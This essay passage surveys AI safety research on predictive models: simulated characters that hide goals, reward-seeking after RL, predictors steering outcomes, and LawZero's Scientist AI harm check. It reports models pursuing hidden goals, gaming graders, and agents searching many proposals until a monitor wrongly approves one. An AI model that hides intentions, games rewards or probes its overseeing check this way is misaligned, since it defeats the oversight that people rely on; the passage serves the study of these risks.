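Careful prompts can't do much about this, because anything in a prompt could also appear in a simulation. The probability of a simulation sets another limit on how unlikely a prompt can safely be, and asking about the past doesn't lower that probability. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers would need to inspect the network's internals to be confident of avoiding the problem.

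The people in a predicted world might also suspect that they are in a simulation. If a company based its decisions on an imaginary interview with Bill Gates, the predicted Gates might work out the purpose from the questions and change his answers. Jose describes a worse case, in which a predicted character wants to affect the outside world and behaves normally until somebody asks for something important, such as the design of an AI. A less suspicious prompt would help, but users can't choose one as easily if they set the condition through fine-tuning.

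### How far the method could go

Even if every defence worked, Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the method to scale indefinitely. They put its upper limit at what some group of highly capable people could achieve under ideal conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a request goes beyond anything people could do, the model can only attribute the result to an AI. They hope work below this limit would be enough to help make the next generation of AI safe.

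The method also relies on everyone who uses the model being careful. Training a powerful predictor is expensive, but trying a reckless prompt on one is easy. Someone curious about their great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, might get text from a distant future full of powerful AIs. Others might deliberately ask for weapon designs from a world at war. Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the largest difficulties with the approach, because the first group to build such a model would have to achieve something important with it before less careful groups caught up.

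### Are today's assistants still predictors?

All of this assumes that the model is a predictor. If it is an agent with its own goal, changing the prompt won't stop it from pursuing that goal. After language models learn to predict text, developers now train them heavily with reinforcement learning, and Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure in 2023 how this changed the models. They used the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a predictor with a built-in condition.

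Korbak and colleagues' result supports the hypothesis in theory, because the best policy under a KL penalty is the original model after a Bayesian update. Real training doesn't necessarily reach that policy. One sign is that trained models often lose much of the original variety in their answers. The reward also doesn't determine which condition the model is updated on. A high score for helpfulness is consistent with both "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

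Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, which makes Claude, make the most detailed case that assistants are still predictors. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain emergent misalignment, since a person who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. It would also explain why inoculation prompts help, because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice. In another experiment they cite, a model learned from documents that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German without having seen any examples.

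Assistants also make mistakes that would make sense for a human character. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people like sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Studies of the networks' internal activity provide similar evidence. When researchers strengthen patterns that represent sarcasm or secrecy in human writing, the Assistant also becomes sarcastic or secretive.

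One of these examples resembles the danger that a model will infer that an AI wrote the text it is continuing. When somebody began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that Claude's training rewarded this goal. The model probably took it from well-known stories about dangerous AIs. Hubinger and colleagues had advised against asking a model to predict an AI for much the same reason, but nearly every commercial assistant is a model playing the part of an AI.

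This is good evidence that trained assistants still draw on characters from their training text. It is weaker evidence that a model works out what kind of world would have produced a document, which careful prompting requires. A model could play a consistent character without estimating the chance of a chip shortage or a forged endorsement. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is, particularly whether the network has goals apart from the character's.

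Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models behave less like predictors of text. The later versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested sided more with whatever they had learned the grader would reward. An agent seeking reward would do this, but so might a model predicting a character who likes to please graders. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering also behaved less like simple predictors when their prompts contained earlier mistakes, though reinforcement learning may not have been the cause.

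In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) estimated a 1–5% chance that prediction training by itself would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, down from 5–10% in early 2024. The estimate had fallen by late 2025 because much larger models still behaved like predictors after that training. Hubinger also thought that the reinforcement learning done by then mostly brought out characters the model could already simulate.

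But training may bring out different characters in stronger models. A weak model plays a superintelligent AI badly, and training favours characters that the model plays well, such as the AIs of fiction. As the model improves, its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave becomes more useful and earns more reward. This is the same problem as with the excellent text, except that it comes from reinforcement learning instead of the prompt. A hostile superintelligent character might also hide its intentions much better than current hostile characters do.

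Hubinger's greatest concern was training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. Success at these tasks depends on gaining resources and influence, so enough training could produce a consistent agent instead of selecting a character. In early 2024 Hubinger had put the chance of a catastrophe from such training at 20–25%, higher than for either of the other routes. In November 2025 Hubinger wrote that developers had done little of it but were clearly moving towards it.

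## Predictors trained to ignore the effects of their answers, 2020 to 2026

A system that only makes predictions can raise its score by predicting better or by making events easier to predict. A news recommender, for example, could learn its readers' tastes, or it could drive away the readers whose clicks are hardest to guess. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when training leads a system to make events easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the system learns to behave as though it didn't.

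In the simplest test, a system predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the honest prediction for each is zero. If both normally have a variance of 1, these predictions have an average squared error of 2 per step. But whenever the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first is exactly zero at the next step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes all the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

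Ordinary training didn't produce this trick, because each adjustment reduces the error on the current step, while the trick reduces the error only on the next one. The result changed when the team added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly varies their settings. Copies that happened to predict more than 0.5 had smaller total errors, so the outer loop kept them, even though the definition of a good prediction hadn't changed.

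In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by ½ and raised its next reward by 1. Training counted only the immediate reward, so the agent should have defected, and with ordinary training it did. Population-based training often produced cooperation, especially when the population was large and its members were compared frequently.

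This happened even when the outer loop compared the copies after every step, so that later rewards could not affect the comparison. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a copy cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be higher. The outer loop favours an action because of what it indicates about the past, much like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Q-learning failed in a similar way without an outer loop, mostly cooperating by the end of 10 of 30 runs, but only when the team gave it a particular starting history.

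One remedy is to keep moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of steering goes to a different learner. This nearly eliminated steering in most of these tests, but it failed in a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In that simulation, seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers used the site more if they liked the articles it showed them.

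Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also led the recommender to change simulated readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained normally. The team built these influences into the simulation, so the results don't show how real readers respond, but they do show that a harmless training method can become harmful when developers add a selection step around it.

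### What old data can't settle

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores its own influence when choosing an answer, and consequence-aware if it doesn't. Both kinds can fit the same historical records perfectly, so the records can't show how a system should treat its own influence. This problem also affects language models trained on old text.

The two kinds of oracle would behave differently once people read their answers. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of an event makes 80% correct, and announcing 30% makes 30% correct. Under the grade used earlier for forecasts of the company's projects, the first answer earns 0.84 on average and the second 0.79. An oracle that maximizes its expected grade would therefore announce 80%, while one that only reports its estimates would have no reason to prefer either answer. The post suggests that training might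 favour the second kind because it requires one less calculation.

The records also can't show whether an oracle treats each question separately. It could instead have learned to maximize its total accuracy over all questions, in which case it would gain from a stream of easy ones, or to minimize its total error, in which case it would gain from stopping people asking. A commenter objected that oracles would obviously treat questions separately by default. One of the post's writers thought this more likely than not, but replied that nothing in training favors it and nobody could yet guarantee or test for it.

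Armstrong described the danger that an oracle considering only the current question might still cooperate with similar oracles. Several different objectives in this setting are simple and fit the data, which weakens Hubinger and colleagues' hope that prediction would be easier to train for because it is a simple objective.

### Separating what people say from what is true

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train for consequence-blindness, meaning that a predictor ignores the effects of its answers. The design, called Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, describes the aim as a highly intelligent system with few ways to act and no goals of its own. The system's central component, the Predictor, is a network that takes a statement y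 and a condition x and returns a probability, Q(y | x).

The Predictor learns from much the same text as a language model, but a program first labels each record. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Nearly everything else is labeled as a claim made by a particular source. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company's statement that its product is safe is treated as evidence that the company said so, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question.

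Training then has the Predictor explain the records using statements whose truth nobody has observed. When it explains a claim, these must include a statement about whether the claim is true. For example, suppose the company would call its product safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't. The company's claim that the product is safe then multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.1. If an independent laboratory would call the product safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 10% of the time if it weren't, a favourable report multiplies the odds by 9. Starting from even odds, the company's claim raises the probability of safety to 52%, and the laboratory's report then raises it to 91%.

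With Scientist AI, people could ask whether the diamond in the vault is safe, not just what a camera or a newspaper would report. But nearly all the records outside science and mathematics are claims, so the Predictor might learn to treat "the diamond is safe" as meaning "reliable people would say the diamond is safe".

Bengio and colleagues reply that the same hidden fact has to explain many different records, including translations, contradictions and measurements, and that a wrong meaning would explain them less efficiently. This is plausible where independent evidence exists, but if a thief's picture fools every camera, the records look the same whether or not the diamond is there, and an honest predictor must remain uncertain. The paper treats the reply as an assumption that needs testing, and accepts that the network might contain knowledge it can't express in words. Bengio's *Disentangling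 Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a more modest goal, a system that may withhold what it has learned but won't lie.

### Shuffling the future

The training target is the Bayesian posterior P_n(y | x), the probability that follows from a starting belief P₀ and a fixed dataset D_n of n records. Training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares a predictor rewarded in this way to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

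To make this requirement exact, the paper imagines relabelling possible futures. A shuffle, σ, pairs each possible world with another that has the same past, without changing the probability that P₀ gives to any event. For example, it might swap heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle and every question,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

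The posterior has this property. The shuffle leaves the dataset alone and preserves the starting probabilities, so

P_n(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, D_n) / P₀(σx, D_n) = P₀(y, x, D_n) / P₀(x, D_n) = P_n(y | x).

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the predictor announces the chance that it will go up. Any announcement between ¼ and ¾ becomes the true chance, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to announce. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by announcing ¾ whenever the number is below 10 and ¼ whenever it is above.

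Swapping up with down is a shuffle here, so a consequence-invariant predictor's announcements at 5 and −5 must add up to 1. The steering predictor violates this requirement because it announces ¾ at both. But a predictor could meet the requirement and still steer towards 0 by announcing ¼ at 5 and ¾ at −5. The protection against steering therefore depends on how many symmetries the future has, and there is no protection where the past already determines what will happen.

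The paper doesn't require every trained predictor to be consequence-invariant, because an imperfect network will make some lopsided errors. It requires this of the objective J, which measures the distance from the posterior, and of each training step:

J(σQ) = J(Q), and P(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = P(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

where Q_t is the predictor after t steps. Training then gives no advantage to a predictor that steers towards +10 over one that steers towards −10. Either could still arise by accident, so the safety argument also has to show that such accidents are rare.

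### Checking an answer or an action

Before releasing an answer, a surrounding program has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if people receive the answer and if they receive none. The program withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a chosen threshold. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor might put the recipe's chance of working at 55% and the chance of harm from saying so at 30%. If the chance of harm were 1% without an answer, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the program would return "no prediction".

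The same check could apply to another AI's actions. Lu and Bengio imagine an agent that wants to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The program then uses fixed thresholds to decide whether to allow the patch, ask a person or choose a safer option.

These questions need the interventional form, P(H | do(action)). If agents propose emergency patches mainly during attacks, a proposal is evidence of an attack, and ordinary conditioning would make a helpful patch look harmful. The paper therefore requires the Predictor to treat releasing an answer as an intervention, which can change its estimates about the future but not about the past.

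Self-confirming answers remain possible. The startup would succeed with probability 0.1 if the announced forecast were 0.1, and with probability 0.9 if it were 0.9, so both forecasts are consistent. The Predictor is not trained to favour either, and the surrounding program chooses between them by a written rule, such as picking the answer with the lower risk of harm. People still have to decide which answer to prefer, but they can inspect a rule in a program much more easily than a preference inside a network.

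### A bound on dangerous predictors

If training reached the posterior exactly, and the posterior was safe behind this check, the system would be safe too. The main theorem, Theorem 5.26, concerns the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the check would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. These are the odds under the posterior, so the definition excludes hazards that the data don't reveal.

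The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar values of J. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when training starts, and let C limit how many times larger training can make the fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R.

The inequality needs two assumptions:

1. A finite C exists that works for every band and every training step.
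2. Training never reaches a set of predictors that had zero probability at the start.

Concluding that the system is safe requires several more:

3. R is very small, because H requires many coordinated errors, and C is not large enough to cancel this.
4. J is zero only at the posterior, and it gives real weight to questions about harm.
5. Training is consequence-invariant, and no explicit signal rewards the effects of answers.
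6. Nobody has chosen the starting belief or the data to produce harmful answers.
7. The posterior itself is safe behind the check over the whole period of use.
8. The surrounding program chooses answers only by explicit rules that people have checked.

By definition, at most a fraction R of any band is dangerous at the start. By the first assumption, training can raise this to at most C · R. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average over the bands, so it is also at most C · R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

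The seventh assumption doesn't hold automatically, because small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, the total increase of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. According to the paper, developers must check or assume that this doesn't happen.

### Are dangerous predictors really rare?

The theorem is little more than the statement that the final fraction can't exceed the initial fraction times the growth that training allows. The argument that R and C are small makes this bound significant, but the paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

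The paper illustrates why R might be small with the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users would require the Predictor to make 100 wrong judgments about each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all of them.

An appendix develops the idea geometrically. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. On average, those m dimensions account for a fraction m/d of the arrow's squared length. The chance that they account for at least a larger fraction v is at most

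exp(−(d/2) · [v ln(vd/m) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m/d))]).

With 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter, the average is 1%. The chance of reaching 10% is below 10^−313.

But real errors may be far from independent. A single fault, such as judging every reply in a soothing tone to be safe, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million had that fault, R would be at least one in a million in some band, however many errors the harm required. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the appendix notes that its estimate could fail if the harmful errors match patterns that many networks share. Without independence, though, the enormous numbers no longer support the claim that R is small.

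The argument about C is that training receives no signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something that does affect training. This removes the most obvious way for C to be large, but a network could still learn a hidden goal because the goal happens to help it fit the data.

The paper reports no experiments. It suggests searching for dangerous predictors among trained networks with similar losses, and testing whether anything visible during training, such as the gradients, predicts which ones are dangerous. Finding many would disprove a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Sampling random networks instead would be hard, because they almost never predict well and it would take too many to find enough accurate ones to check. LawZero presents the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions,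 not an absolute guarantee.

### Rare questions, retraining and selection

When a question's condition is very improbable, the posterior still gives an answer, but the Predictor's answer may be badly wrong. The argument for the Predictor's accuracy relies only on the assumption that large errors become rare among the questions people actually ask. A predictor that fails on one question in a million could therefore fail on every question about some unusual kind of disaster. The paper recommends wider safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large, but this helps only if the Predictor's uncertainty is high on those questions.

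Asking the Predictor about facts has an advantage over prompting a language model, because a user can suppose that a disaster has destroyed the chip factories without supposing that a newspaper reported it. This rules out a forged report as an explanation. An improbable condition might still imply that a hostile AI exists, but the Predictor would return a probability rather than a document that such an AI might have written.

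Another problem arises if the results of published answers become training data. The paper replies that each training run uses a fixed dataset. Results may enter the data for a later run, but they can't reward the current predictor for having caused them. Armstrong's erasures instead prevent anyone from reading an answer.

The paper has no theorem about a series of runs, which could still move towards a self-confirming answer. For the company Alice asked about, the forecasts would climb from 6 towards 10.5 if each new predictor learned only the latest profit and announced that. Recording each announcement along with the profit would let a good model separate the announcement's effect from the profit the company would have made anyway. The paper also suggests deliberately creating small cases of self-confirming predictions and adding the results to the data.

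Developers could also bring back the incentive by choosing among trained models according to how their predictions turn out in use, as population-based training did automatically. Bengio and colleagues forbid this and allow developers to compare versions only on the fixed data. Breaking the rule once might do limited damage. If each training run has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a dangerous predictor, choosing the best of 1,000 runs can't raise the chance above one in a million. That limit doesn't apply if developers repeatedly copy and modify the winners. The rule also doesn't stop customers from favouring companies whose predictions keep coming true, a form of selection the paper doesn't discuss.

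### An agent that searches for approval

The check on an agent's actions is less reliable if the agent can try many proposals. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful proposal in a million. An agent that tries a million independent harmful proposals has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. It can keep changing the question until the answer is favourable, without persuading or altering the Predictor. The paper excludes both adversarial questions and agents built around the Predictor from its safety argument.

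Bengio acknowledged the problem in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, saying that a clever agent might find cases where the check gives the wrong answer, as people do when they jailbreak a language model. Bengio's solution is for the Predictor to estimate how far it can trust each answer, so that the program can reject proposals when the answer is unreliable.

If this caught 99% of the mistakes, the chance of a harmful approval in a million tries would fall from 63% to about 1%. But the search would then favour proposals on which the Predictor is wrong and confident, and an estimate that works on ordinary questions may fail on those proposals. Bengio is also developing an agent that would choose actions by asking the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal safely. This agent would optimize against the Predictor's answers, so it would need protection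 from the same kind of error.
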